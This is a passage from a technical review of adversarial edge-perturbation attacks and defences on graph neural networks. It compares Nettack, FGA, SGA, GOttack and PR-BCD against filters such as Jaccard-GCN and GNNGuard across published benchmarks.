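The models with E5-Large features had higher clean accuracy and lost less of it under attack. Other language models helped less reliably. With LLaMA-2 features, the GCN lost 16.9% of its clean accuracy on PubMed, compared with 14.0% with word features. The network also mattered. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours', lost only 0.2% of its accuracy on PubMed with E5-Large features.

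These drops are probably too small to show what a strong attack can do. On Cora, Metattack lowered the ordinary GCN's accuracy by 6.4 points with 20% of the edges, while the Meta-Self attack in the GraD experiments lowered it by 5.9 points with only 5%. DICE, at 40% of the edges, did more damage on Cora than Metattack did at 20%. In *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, an earlier study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also ran Metattack at 20% on Cora and PubMed and found far larger losses. Accuracy fell by 35.5% on average for an ordinary GCN and by 23.1% for models with language-model features, with a worst case of 37.9%. The new features helped in both studies, but the remaining accuracy differed. A weaker variant or different settings of Metattack in the 2026 test could explain the gap.

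Some targeted attacks still greatly reduced accuracy in the 2026 test. Ma and colleagues allowed up to five flips per target and chose only targets with more than ten neighbours. On Tape-arxiv23, SGA cut the GCN's accuracy on these nodes from 68.5% to 24.8% with word features and from 77.8% to 44.2% with E5-Large. LLaMA-2 features gave no protection there, as accuracy fell from 76.1% to 24.5%.

Language models may have seen Cora and PubMed, including the labels, during training, which could make them look more robust than they are. To check this, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned E5-Large on Tape-arxiv23 with between 0% and 100% of the training data taken from the test set. More overlap raised accuracy under attack but hardly changed the share of accuracy lost to the attacks.

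The attacker in these experiments was also at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues generated their poisoned graphs from word features, so the surrogate used different features from the victim. An attacker who runs the text through a language model might choose better edges.

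## Which edges do the attacks choose, and can a defence use that?

Attacks that score edge flips by gradients, averaged gradients or exact margins tend to choose similar edges. They add more edges than they remove, and most of the new edges link the target to a node of another class with different features. Wu and colleagues noticed this in 2019 and proposed deleting such edges before training. Their filter protected most targets from attackers who didn't know about it, but an attacker who does know can choose other edges.

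### What the chosen edges have in common

Wu and colleagues examined the flips made by four attacks: FGSM (which uses the loss gradient), JSMA, IG-JSMA and Nettack. Edge changes did more damage than feature changes, which generally failed to change the predicted class on their own. This makes sense for a GCN, because one new edge adds a neighbour's whole feature vector to the target's sum, while a feature change alters a single entry.

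To compare the words in two papers u and v, they used the Jaccard similarity:

J_uv = M₁₁ / (M₀₁ + M₁₀ + M₁₁)

M₁₁ is the number of words that both papers contain, and M₀₁ and M₁₀ are the numbers of words that only one contains. Words missing from both papers don't count. Two papers with 20 words each, four of them shared, have a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11.

Wu and colleagues then trained a GCN on Cora-ML and examined the nodes it classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. After the FGSM attack, these nodes had many more neighbours that were dissimilar to them. Nettack's flips showed the same pattern. Node 200, for example, had three neighbours. Nettack removed its link to node 1582 (similarity 0.113) and linked it to nodes 1762 and 350, with which it shared no words. Nettack could also change features in this test, but it changed only edges.

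These attacks select nodes whose features support a wrong class, and such nodes usually share few words with the target. The low similarity is a side effect, because none of the attacks measures similarity, and an attacker could avoid it if it became a disadvantage.

Later work has also found that attacks add more edges than they remove. Mujkanovic and colleagues saw this in their strongest attacks on an ordinary GCN and on each of seven defended models. Removals mattered more in attacks on single nodes than in global attacks.

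### Why adding an edge usually does more harm

Part of the reason is that the attacker has more edges to choose from when adding than when removing. In a direct attack on a Cora paper with four neighbours, the attacker can remove any of four edges or add any of 2,703.

The normalisation also reduces the effect of a removal. In the one-layer example from the earlier sections, the target and its two neighbours all have a feature score of +1, and the margin is 1. Removing one neighbour lowers the margin only to 0.908, because the remaining terms gain weight. Removing both returns it to 1, because the target's own features then have a weight of 1. Removing the target's own edges therefore cannot change the prediction, but adding the link to q does.

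Removing edges works better when the target's own features point to the wrong class and its neighbours outweigh them. If the target's feature score were −1 instead of +1, the margin would start at 0.333, and removing one neighbour would lower it to −0.092. This might happen with a paper whose vocabulary is unusual for its topic.

In a two-layer GCN, homophily makes edge additions even stronger, because a node also receives features from its new neighbour's neighbours, most of which share the new neighbour's class.

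### Why nodes with few neighbours change class first

Suppose the target has k neighbours like those in the example, each with degree 3 and a feature score of +1. The attacker links it to m papers like q, each with a score of −5.2 and a degree of 9 after the new link. The margin is then

margin = 1/D + k/√(3D) − 5.2m/(3√D), with D = k + 1 + m

D is the target's new degree. The second term is the support from the old neighbours and the third is the evidence from the new ones. Both contain 1/√D, so a higher degree shrinks them by the same factor, and the outcome depends mostly on the numbers of old and new neighbours. The prediction changes when m is a little more than a third of k.

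| Neighbours of the target | New links needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 7 |
| 50 | 17 |

Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that the number of edge flips needed to make a trained model misclassify a single node was usually proportional to the node's degree. When they allowed as many flips as the target had neighbours, their attacks succeeded about as often on nodes with one neighbour as on nodes with five. Nodes with few neighbours are therefore easier targets mainly when every target gets the same number of flips.

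Mujkanovic and colleagues found that their global attacks caused similar misclassification rates among nodes of all degrees, so they couldn't confirm what many researchers have assumed, that global attacks also concentrate on low-degree nodes. The rates may be similar because flipping an edge at a well-connected node also disturbs its many neighbours, which makes up for the smaller effect on the node itself.

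### Choosing nodes by their position

Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *GOttack*, looked for a pattern in the chosen nodes' positions in the graph, not in their features. They used graphlets, which are small connected shapes within a larger graph. The 30 graphlets with two to five nodes contain 73 distinct positions, known as orbits. Orbit 15 is either end of a chain of five nodes. Orbit 18 is the first node in a chain of four that has a fifth node attached to the third.

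For every node, they counted how often it occupies each position. The nodes whose two most frequent positions are orbits 15 and 18 form a category that they call 1518. Nettack chose these nodes far more often than chance would predict on some graphs:

| Graph | Homophily ratio | Share of all nodes | Share of Nettack's first flips | Share of Nettack's second flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolBlogs | 0.91 | 9.4% | 97.5% | 60.0% |
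| Cora | 0.81 | 24.0% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| CiteSeer | 0.74 | 22.0% | 51.6% | 61.3% |
| PubMed | 0.81 | 20.1% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| BlogCatalog | 0.40 | 3.3% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

Alom and colleagues report a similar trend on BlogCatalog, a network of bloggers, but Nettack's first flips there went to 1518 nodes no more often than chance. On PubMed the preference was weak for the first flip and reversed for the second. The pattern is clear on three of the five graphs.

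Their attack, GOttack, uses this pattern to shorten the search:

1. Count the orbits of every node once for the whole graph, which takes 0.17 seconds on Cora.
2. Consider only flips between the target and a 1518 node. These make up about 23% of all nodes.
3. Compute the surrogate's exact margin after each flip, as Nettack does, and make the most damaging one.
4. Repeat step 3 until the budget runs out.

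Alom and colleagues attribute the pattern to distance. They argue that a random walk takes especially long to reach nodes in these orbits, and under homophily a remote node probably belongs to another class. Once the attacker links two distant nodes, their earlier distance no longer matters to the GCN. Degree probably contributes too, because a node tends to be in these orbits when it has fewer neighbours than the nodes a few steps away, and the normalisation gives links to low-degree nodes a large weight.

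GOttack was faster than Nettack on most graphs, taking 512 seconds instead of 917 on BlogCatalog, but it saved no time on PubMed. With one flip per target, it had the highest misclassification rate in 7 of 15 comparisons. The paper gives overall rates of 52.08% for GOttack and 47.02% for Nettack, which are the medians of the 15 results. The means are much closer, at 45.9% for GOttack and 44.8% for Nettack, and SGA has a mean of 46.3%.

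A shorter candidate list can't improve the best score on the surrogate. With one flip, Nettack already tests all the nodes that GOttack tests, apart from those its degree test excludes. Any advantage GOttack has in success rate must come from that test, from how well the flips transfer to the victim, or from chance. The results still show that the attacker can skip three quarters of the nodes without losing much.

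A defender could give less weight to neighbours in the 1518 category. Alom and colleagues point out that the attacker could then switch to other categories, although attacks using those categories were weaker in their experiments.

### Filtering out dissimilar links

Wu and colleagues arrived at their defence through an experiment. They took the Cora-ML node that a GCN classified correctly with the most confidence and attacked it with Nettack. A GCN retrained on the attacked graph misclassified the node with a confidence of 0.998. When they let the GCN learn a weight for each edge during this training, it classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912. All the target's original neighbours shared at least one word with it, so every edge to a node with no shared words came from the attack. The model had learned low weights for most of the edges between dissimilar nodes.

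Learning a weight for every edge adds parameters to the model, so they replaced it with a simple filter. Before training, the defender computes the Jaccard similarity of the two ends of every edge and deletes the edges with a similarity of 0. This takes one pass through the edges and added 7.5 seconds to training on Cora-ML and 3.8 seconds on CiteSeer. Accuracy on the clean graphs hardly changed, going from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on CiteSeer. (These averages leave out training runs with unusually low accuracy.)

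The next table gives the GCN's accuracy on 40 attacked nodes per graph, with retraining after each attack.

| Attack | Cora-ML, no filter | Cora-ML, filter | CiteSeer, no filter | CiteSeer, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.5% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| JSMA | 0% | 77.5% | 5% | 77.5% |
| Nettack | 2.5% | 60.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 75.0% | 2.5% | 80.0% |

Without the filter, the GCN misclassified almost every target. With it, the GCN correctly classified 60% to 78% of the Cora-ML targets and a slightly higher share of the CiteSeer targets. Wu and colleagues conclude that all the attacks seek similar edges and that the defence works regardless of the attack. The first conclusion fits the data well, but the second is too strong, because all four attackers chose their flips without accounting for the filter and wasted part of their budget on edges that it deleted.

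The filter helped much less in Alom and colleagues' test, which allowed a single flip per target. GOttack fooled the ordinary GCN on 41.5% of the Cora targets and the filtered one on 39.0%. Nettack's success rate was higher with the filter (38.0%) than without it (34.1%). If the attacker's only new edge has zero similarity, the filter removes it and the attack has no effect. Many of these edges must therefore have joined papers with at least one word in common, unless the filter itself changed some predictions by deleting genuine edges. Wu and colleagues don't state the budget for their test, but the near-total failure of the unfiltered GCN suggests several flips per target, which would give the filter more to delete.

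### Attackers who know about the filter

An attacker can easily get around the Jaccard filter by choosing nodes that share a word with the target. Suppose that q in the earlier example shares no words with the target and p shares one. The filter blocks q, so the attacker adds a link to p and removes the target's link to an old neighbour. The attack still succeeds, lowering the margin to −0.267, but it needs two flips instead of the one that linking to q would have taken.

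Mujkanovic and colleagues tested this kind of reply systematically. They call an attack adaptive if the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Before running any experiments, they reviewed 49 published defences and chose seven popular ones that represent different approaches. They tested each on Cora-ML and CiteSeer against targeted and global attacks, with edges flipped before or after training. They tuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the results.

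| Defence | How it works | How the adaptive attack got around it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | Considers only edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation | Prefers edges that the approximation preserves |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph during training | Uses several models with different random seeds to choose flips |
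| GNNGuard | Reduces the weight of edges between nodes with dissimilar representations | Keeps the derivatives of edges that the defence would cut |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the features | Fixes the random seed and starts from flips that worked against ProGNN |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions and gives less weight to uncertain features | Uses an ordinary gradient attack |
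| Soft-Median-GDC | Gives less weight to unusual neighbours | Computes distances to all nodes, so that absent edges also have derivatives |

The attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop. Gradient attacks needed no changes, because the derivative for a deleted edge is zero, and Nettack only needed a shorter list of candidates. The new edges no longer joined nodes with zero similarity, but they joined nodes of different classes as often as in attacks on an ordinary GCN, and those connections cause the damage.

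Adaptive attacks lowered the area under the accuracy curve, a summary measure of robustness, by 40% in relative terms on average across all the defences, compared with attacks designed for an undefended GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN under global attack, and most of the rest were about as robust as it was. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage in some settings, though less than their developers had reported.

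SVD-GCN failed most dramatically. Its accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 24% in one of the two global settings and 9% in the other, with budgets of only 2.5% of the edges for poisoning and 5% for evasion. Its developers had observed that Nettack's flips mostly affect the fine detail of the adjacency matrix, so they kept only its main components. An attacker who knows this can give each possible edge a weight for how well it would survive the approximation:

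approximation(A + δA) ≈ approximation(A) + δA ∘ W

Here δA contains the attacker's flips and W the weights. Edges with high weights tend to touch well-connected nodes, and the adaptive attack connected the target nodes to these nodes. The approximation kept the added edges, and the model was very sensitive to them.

Which edges an attack chooses depends on the defence. Successful attacks on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues saw, and removed edges more often than attacks on most other models. A defender who studies the edges one attack flips on an undefended model learns little about what an attacker would do after seeing the defence.

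The same thing happened on OGB-arXiv, which has continuous features instead of word lists. Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted the Jaccard filter to this dataset by using cosine similarity. The filter gave some protection against an attack that wasn't designed to account for it, but under an adaptive PR-BCD attack the filtered GCN did slightly worse than the ordinary one. They ran this test with only one random seed.

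Few real attackers would know a model in such detail, as Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge, so results from attacks that ignore the defence are still useful. But an attacker needs very little knowledge to get around the Jaccard filter. If he suspects that a filter exists, he can avoid linking the target to papers that share no words with it, which probably weakens the attack only slightly.

### Defending without identifying the bad edges

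A defender can also make a prediction harder to change without guessing which edges are false. *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* does this by choosing which nodes to label for training. One method labels the nodes with the highest degree in each class. The other labels nodes one at a time, each time picking the node with the most neighbours that still have few labelled neighbours, so that every unlabelled node ends up near some labelled ones. With these methods, the attacker often needed two to four times as many flips to reach the same success rate as with randomly chosen training nodes. Labelling more randomly chosen nodes didn't reliably have this effect.

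A defender can use this approach only when they choose which nodes to label. Like the Jaccard filter, it assumes homophily, since a labelled neighbour is a useful guide only if neighbours tend to share a class.

### When linked nodes usually differ

In some networks, most links join nodes of different kinds. For example, fraudsters on a payment network may deal mostly with ordinary customers. A similarity filter would then delete the genuine links that reveal a fraudster. It would also keep any links that an attacker adds between fraudsters, because their features are similar. Those added links would mislead a model that has learned that fraudsters deal with ordinary customers.

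The filter seems to be of little use on BlogCatalog, where only 40% of the links join nodes of the same class. In Alom and colleagues' one-flip test, adding the filter changed the share of misclassified targets from 20.0% to 19.0% for Nettack, from 22.0% to 20.0% for GOttack, and from 24.0% to 25.0% for SGA. The filter also did little on Cora in the same test, so low homophily may not be the main reason.

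The filter also needs informative features. PolBlogs has none, so researchers usually give each blog a single feature that no other blog has. Any two blogs then have a Jaccard similarity of 0, and the filter should delete every edge. Wu and colleagues left PolBlogs out of their defence test, but when Alom and colleagues tested the filter on it, the filtered GCN misclassified 43% to 53% of the targets, compared with 37% to 41% for the ordinary GCN. With two classes, random guessing would misclassify about 50%.

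## Which attack succeeds most often under equal conditions?

The papers that introduced the main attacks report conflicting results on which is strongest. In 2018, Zügner and colleagues found that Nettack beat a gradient attack on all three of their graphs. That year, Chen and colleagues found that their own gradient attack, FGA, beat Nettack on all three of theirs. In 2019, Wu and colleagues found no difference in success rate between Nettack and a gradient attack. The table gives the share of target nodes that a GCN misclassified after retraining on the changed graph. All the attacks changed the target's own edges.

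| Test | Graph | Gradient attack | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zügner and colleagues | Cora-ML | 97% | 99% |
| Zügner and colleagues | CiteSeer | 93% | 98% |
| Zügner and colleagues | PolBlogs | 59% | 94% |
| Chen and colleagues | Cora | 100% | 92.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | CiteSeer | 100% | 87.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | PolBlogs | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Cora | 97.5% | 97.5% |
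| Wu and colleagues | CiteSeer | 97.5% | 97.5% |

### Why the early results disagree

On the citation graphs, the budgets were large enough for nearly every attack to succeed, so the gaps between methods amount to a few nodes. Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 targets on each of five splits, and Nettack led on Cora-ML by about four targets in 200. In Wu and colleagues' test, each 97.5% success rate means that the attack failed on one target in 40.

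Chen and colleagues found a wider gap. On Cora, where they attacked 20 random nodes per class, FGA led by about ten targets out of 140. Their Nettack result is odd, though, because Nettack fooled fewer targets than it did for Zügner and colleagues, even with more flips allowed. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 20 flips per target, while Zügner and colleagues allowed the target's degree plus two, or about six for a typical paper.

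Nettack's degree test may be part of the explanation, since it can block more candidate flips as the changes around one node add up. Chen and colleagues also used Nettack only to change edges, whereas in Zügner and colleagues' test it could apparently change the words in a paper too. FGA took its gradients from a GCN, the same kind of network as the victim, while Nettack chose its changes using a linear surrogate.

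The PolBlogs results are harder to explain. The gradient attack of Zügner and colleagues fooled the GCN on 59% of the targets with about 29 flips for a typical blog, while Chen and colleagues' FGA fooled it on 86% with at most 20. Nettack's ability to change features can't explain its large lead in the first test, because the blogs have no features. The targets differed, since Zügner and colleagues included the ten nodes that the model classified most confidently. The two gradient attacks may also differ, because FGA computes a new gradient after every flip and Zügner and colleagues don't say whether their baseline does. If the baseline ranked all the flips once, many of the later ones could have been poor choices.

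The rule for the budget matters most for well-connected nodes. Chen and colleagues attacked the 40 nodes with the highest degree in each graph, again with at most 20 flips. On PolBlogs, direct FGA fooled the GCN on 45% of these hubs, while Nettack and DICE, whose changes are partly random, each fooled it on 10%. Zügner and colleagues let the budget grow with the degree, and Nettack left only 5% of targets with more than 100 neighbours correctly classified, compared with 0.3% of those with one to five. Nettack therefore looks nearly as strong on hubs as on other nodes when the budget grows with degree, but nearly ineffective on hubs when the budget is capped at 20 flips.

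Wu and colleagues distinguished the attacks only by their classification margins. On Cora, IG-JSMA's average margin was about 0.06 lower than Nettack's. Margins for individual targets varied by 0.1 to 0.3 around the averages, so each average has an error of roughly 0.02 to 0.05, which is about as large as IG-JSMA's lead. IG-JSMA's lead on CiteSeer is somewhat more convincing, because it was at least 0.07 over every other attack.

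The early papers also disagree about influence attacks, which leave the target's own edges alone. When Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack through five of the target's neighbours, the GCN still classified 67% of the Cora-ML targets and 86% of the PolBlogs targets correctly. Random direct changes did more damage, reducing these figures to 61% and 36%. Chen and colleagues' indirect FGA fooled the GCN on 88% of the Cora targets but only 26% of the PolBlogs targets. It was allowed 20 edge flips, anywhere in the graph except at the target.

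In an appendix to their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues list further problems with the original tests. Zügner and colleagues published neither their data splits nor the spread of their results, and Chen and colleagues did not release their code. It is unclear whether either group tuned the victim models. The tests of PR-BCD, the block version of projected gradient descent (PGD), did not include Nettack or FGA.

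### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues ran seven attacks in the same way on the same targets and victim networks: Nettack, FGA, SGA, GOttack, PGD, PR-BCD and their own simple baseline, L¹D-RND. They tested the attacks on four undefended and nine defended networks, using six graphs.

For each of the five smaller graphs, the procedure was as follows:

1. Draw five random splits, each with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing.
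2. On each split, train the victim with many combinations of settings on the clean graph and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. Tune the attackers' surrogate models in the same way.
3. Train the chosen victim three times from different starting weights.
4. Pick 50 test nodes that the victim classifies correctly, ten from each of the benchmark's five groups (highest and lowest degree, highest and lowest margin, and random).
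5. Attack each target with one to five flips, check the victim's prediction, retrain the victim on the changed graph and check again. Then restore the graph.

Each success rate is an average over 15 runs of 50 targets, or 750 attacks. Tuning took 354,501 of the 453,461 training runs. The GCN alone had 2,187 combinations of settings. These included two, three or four layers, so the victim model could have more than the two layers that most of the original attack papers assumed.

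The L¹D-RND baseline uses no model. For each flip, it decides at random whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the best-connected node in the sample. To remove one, it draws a sample of the target's original neighbours and cuts the link to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest sum of feature values. It beat purely random flips in 84% of the settings.

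### Success rates against a GCN

The table gives the share of targets that a GCN misclassified after one edge flip, without retraining. Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilous networks of Wikipedia pages, meaning that linked pages usually belong to different classes, unlike linked papers in the citation graphs.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
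| L¹D-RND | 13.2% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 24.9% | 21.9% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 23.5% | 34.3% | 52.0% | 45.5% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 25.5% | 35.6% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 25.6% | 35.9% | 13.3% | 23.5% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 25.5% | 34.1% | 47.7% | 44.0% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 28.1% | 33.7% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 34.5% | 29.6% | 69.9% | 58.0% |

On Cora, the six real attacks are within six points of one another. Results varied by four to five points across the 15 runs, so each average has an error of about one point. PR-BCD's lead over FGA and SGA is clearly larger than that, but Nettack beat PGD by only two targets out of 750, and the order of FGA, GOttack, PGD and Nettack could easily be due to chance.

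The choice of targets narrows the differences in success rate between attacks. The ten targets with the lowest margins are so close to the decision boundary that any sensible edge flip should usually change their predicted class, while one flip will rarely do so for the ten best-connected nodes. The attacks therefore differ mainly on the other 30 targets.

PR-BCD probably leads on the small citation graphs because it searches with the gradients of a full GCN, then samples discrete flips and keeps the most damaging sample. This checks its choice with an exact calculation on the same kind of network as the victim. FGA also uses a GCN but chooses flips by gradient alone, while Nettack calculates the effect of each flip exactly but on a linear model.

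The gaps narrow further with a larger budget. The next table gives the results for five flips after the GCN retrained on the changed graph.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 34.7% | 42.9% | 23.2% |
| PGD | 58.5% | 57.7% | 45.5% |
| SGA | 63.7% | 60.3% | 54.4% |
| GOttack | 63.2% | 62.0% | 59.2% |
| Nettack | 63.1% | 63.3% | 58.4% |
| PR-BCD | 63.7% | 63.7% | 54.4% |
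| FGA | 65.1% | 63.7% | 58.0% |

FGA and Nettack are within two points of each other on all three graphs. After retraining, Nettack led FGA by 3.5 points on Cora with one flip but trailed it by two with five. This would make sense if exact scoring matters mainly when the attacker has few flips. An attacker who can make five flips and recomputes the gradient after each will probably find most of the good edges anyway.

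PGD, by contrast, is the weakest real attack at five flips. Xu and colleagues designed it in 2019 to spread hundreds of flips over a graph, so it has little to coordinate when it attacks one node with five flips.

### Other networks and other graphs

PR-BCD's advantage mostly disappears when the victim isn't a GCN. Ngo and colleagues rank the attacks from 1 (most successful) to 7 in each setting. The table gives the average rank over the three citation graphs and five budgets, without retraining. GIN and GraphSAGE combine the neighbours' features differently from a GCN, and PNA combines them in several ways at once.

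| Victim | Nettack | GOttack | FGA | PR-BCD | SGA | PGD | L¹D-RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.20 | 2.87 | 3.40 | 2.47 | 5.13 | 4.93 | 7.00 |
| GIN | 1.27 | 3.27 | 3.60 | 3.73 | 4.60 | 4.93 | 6.60 |
| GraphSAGE | 1.53 | 3.67 | 3.00 | 3.93 | 4.60 | 5.00 | 6.27 |
| PNA | 1.53 | 4.07 | 3.87 | 4.60 | 4.27 | 5.93 | 3.73 |

Nettack ranks first against every victim model, with its smallest lead against the GCN. With two to five flips, it had the highest success rate in 36 of 48 settings. PR-BCD does about as well when the attacker knows that the victim is a GCN, but Nettack is the better choice on a citation graph when the victim model is unknown.

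A difference in success rate between Nettack and FGA can come from their surrogate models as well as from how each attack scores flips. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a linear surrogate for Nettack and SGA and a GCN for FGA. Ngo and colleagues list a GCN as the surrogate for every attack except SGA, which uses a linear model, but Nettack's formula for updating scores also assumes a linear model.

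The L¹D-RND baseline had the highest one-flip success rate against PNA on all three citation graphs, with 33.2% on Cora compared with 28.5% for Nettack. A GCN's degree normalisation gives little weight to a link from a hub, which would explain why the baseline does so badly against GCNs, and networks without this normalisation lack that protection.

On heterophilous graphs, the ranking reverses. The table gives average ranks over all the undefended victims.

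| Attack | Citation graphs | Heterophilous graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| L¹D-RND | 6.27 | 2.33 |

With one flip, Nettack fooled the GCN on 1.9% of the Squirrel targets, and FGA fooled it on 62.4%. Ngo and colleagues don't explain why Nettack did so poorly. GOttack, which scores flips the same way, also did poorly, so the cause may be the scoring or something else the two share. The linear surrogate can't be the whole reason, because SGA also uses one and fooled the GCN on 52% of the Squirrel targets.

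The other attacks' success on Squirrel is also surprising, because the average page there has about 83 neighbours and one new edge should hardly change the sum. Perhaps most of the GCN's correct predictions have narrow margins when neighbours reveal little about a page's class. Across all the attacks and undefended networks, one flip fooled the victim 34% of the time on the heterophilous graphs and 28% on the citation graphs. With five flips, the citation graphs were more vulnerable, at 52% against 47%.

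These results need some caution because the only two heterophilous graphs come from the same source and the results vary widely from run to run. The baseline's average of 24.9% on Squirrel has a standard deviation of 33 points, so it must have fooled the GCN on most targets in some runs and on almost none in others.

### How much the targets and the victim matter

Ngo and colleagues then tested how much their own choices affected the results. When they replaced the targets chosen by degree with random ones, success rates rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points: about 7 on Cora, 7.5 on CiteSeer and 15 on PubMed. The largest rise was 26 points, for PR-BCD with three flips against a GCN on PubMed.

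The next table shows why. It gives the average success rate of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD against the four undefended networks, grouped by how many neighbours the target has.

| Neighbours | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The same attacks that almost always succeed on a paper with one neighbour usually fail on a paper with ten. For the ten highest-degree targets in each run, average success rates ranged from 5% to 28%, depending on the attack and the graph. Success rates do not fall perfectly smoothly as degree rises, and results for well-connected nodes vary a lot between runs.

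Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstated both the strength of the attacks and the fragility of the networks. This is right for an attacker who can make only a few changes, but the results of Zügner and colleagues show that hubs can still be vulnerable to an attacker whose budget grows with the target's degree. The realistic budget depends on the application. A popular account on a social network gains and loses friends all the time, so 30 fake friends may attract no more attention than three would on a small account.

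Tuning the victim network raised or lowered attack success rates by 5.2 points on average, with changes ranging from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 19. On Cora and CiteSeer, tuned networks were usually easier to fool than networks with fixed settings. For example, SGA's success rate against GIN after retraining differed by 15 points on average. On PubMed, tuning sometimes made the networks more robust, especially GraphSAGE.

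Tuning can also change how the attacks rank. Against GIN and GraphSAGE, it lowered the L¹D-RND baseline's success rate by about nine points and its rank by 2.7 places on average. A new attack tested on an untuned network could therefore appear no better than the baseline, or far better, depending on the settings.

Target selection and tuning affect the success rate more than most differences between attacks do. On a citation graph, switching between Nettack and FGA changes the success rate against a GCN by two to five percentage points, while choosing different targets can change it by ten.

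### Attacks on defended networks

The defences reduce the success rates and change the ranking of the attacks. GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, was the strongest defence on the citation graphs. With one flip, the seven attacks fooled it on an average of 5.0% of the targets, or 5.9% when it was retrained. With five flips, the average rose to about 18%.

Against GNNGuard, with one flip and no retraining, the attacks differ very little. On Cora, the L¹D-RND baseline reached 6.3% and the best attacks, SGA and GOttack, reached 8.4%. On PubMed, the baseline was the strongest, at 6.5%. Over all budgets, SGA did best most often on Cora, Nettack on CiteSeer and PR-BCD on PubMed.

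The baseline had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 defended settings without retraining and in 18 of 45 with it. Against GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, it won 26 of 30 comparisons. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the defences are designed for carefully optimised flips and work less well against crude ones. A simpler reading is that flips chosen to exploit a surrogate's particular weaknesses do little when the victim lacks those weaknesses, while linking a node to hubs mildly harms many kinds of network.

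It is unclear how well FGA works against defences. Ngo and colleagues write in their main text that it does poorly against all the defended models, but in their appendix they rank it first against ElasticGNN, with an average rank of 2.47. Nettack was the best attack on average against the defended networks on citation graphs.

These figures are also too favourable to the defences, because the attackers didn't design their flips to get around them. Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly against the defended models and found only marginal differences from the ordinary version. But Mujkanovic and colleagues built a separate attack for each defence and defeated GNNGuard and most of the others. Running a standard attack directly on a defended model seems to be much weaker than designing an attack for its specific defence.

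On the heterophilous graphs, the best defence was RUNG, which reduces or removes the weight of edges between nodes with very different features. With one flip and no retraining, no attack succeeded on more than 2.7% of the targets. Retraining RUNG on the changed graph weakened this protection, and FGA then succeeded on 20.5% of the Squirrel targets and 16.4% of the Chameleon targets.

Every attack had a success rate of zero against GNNGuard on Chameleon, at every budget, because GNNGuard had deleted every edge in the graph rather than because it was robust. The network was classifying pages by their features alone, so flipping edges had no effect. The success rate doesn't measure any accuracy lost this way, because the researchers attack only nodes that the network already classifies correctly.

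### Running time and the largest graph

Nettack leads on citation graphs, but it is slower than most of the other attacks. Making one flip at each of 50 PubMed targets took Nettack 424 seconds, PR-BCD 174, FGA 14, and GOttack, which considers only about a quarter of the nodes, 154. PGD took more than an hour because it adjusts a value for every pair of nodes at each step. PR-BCD took about the same time on Cora (159 seconds) as on PubMed because its block of candidates doesn't grow with the graph.

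The largest graph, OGB-arXiv, has 169,343 papers. Ngo and colleagues allowed 120 hours of computing per experiment, and only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished. FGA and PGD ran out of memory. Nettack needed about 21 minutes for one flip at one target, or more than 17 hours for one flip at each of 50 targets. The table gives success rates without retraining.

| Attack | GCN, 1 flip | GCN, 5 flips | GraphSAGE, 1 flip | GraphSAGE, 5 flips |
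|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 16.0% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 34.7% |
| PR-BCD | 23.3% | 39.3% | 20.7% | 28.0% |
| SGA | 36.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 71.3% |

SGA succeeded most often in every setting, and retraining hardly changed its results. Each figure comes from one split and three runs, or 150 attacks, but the gaps are too large to be chance. The results do not show that SGA is the strongest attack on large graphs, because the attacks that came closest to it on small graphs never finished on the large ones. FGA's memory problem comes mainly from how people usually implement it, so a version that uses less memory might well be competitive.

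PR-BCD's weak result contrasts with the 2021 test by Geisler and colleagues, in which it clearly beat SGA on Cora-ML. In the benchmark, with one flip and no retraining, PR-BCD led on Cora and CiteSeer but fell behind every attack except the baseline on PubMed. On OGB-arXiv, it was far behind SGA at every budget. Its random blocks may have come from the whole graph instead of only the pairs that include the target, in which case fewer of the sampled pairs would matter to the target as the graph grew. This is a guess, because Ngo and colleagues don't describe this setting.

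### JSMA and integrated gradients in recent tests

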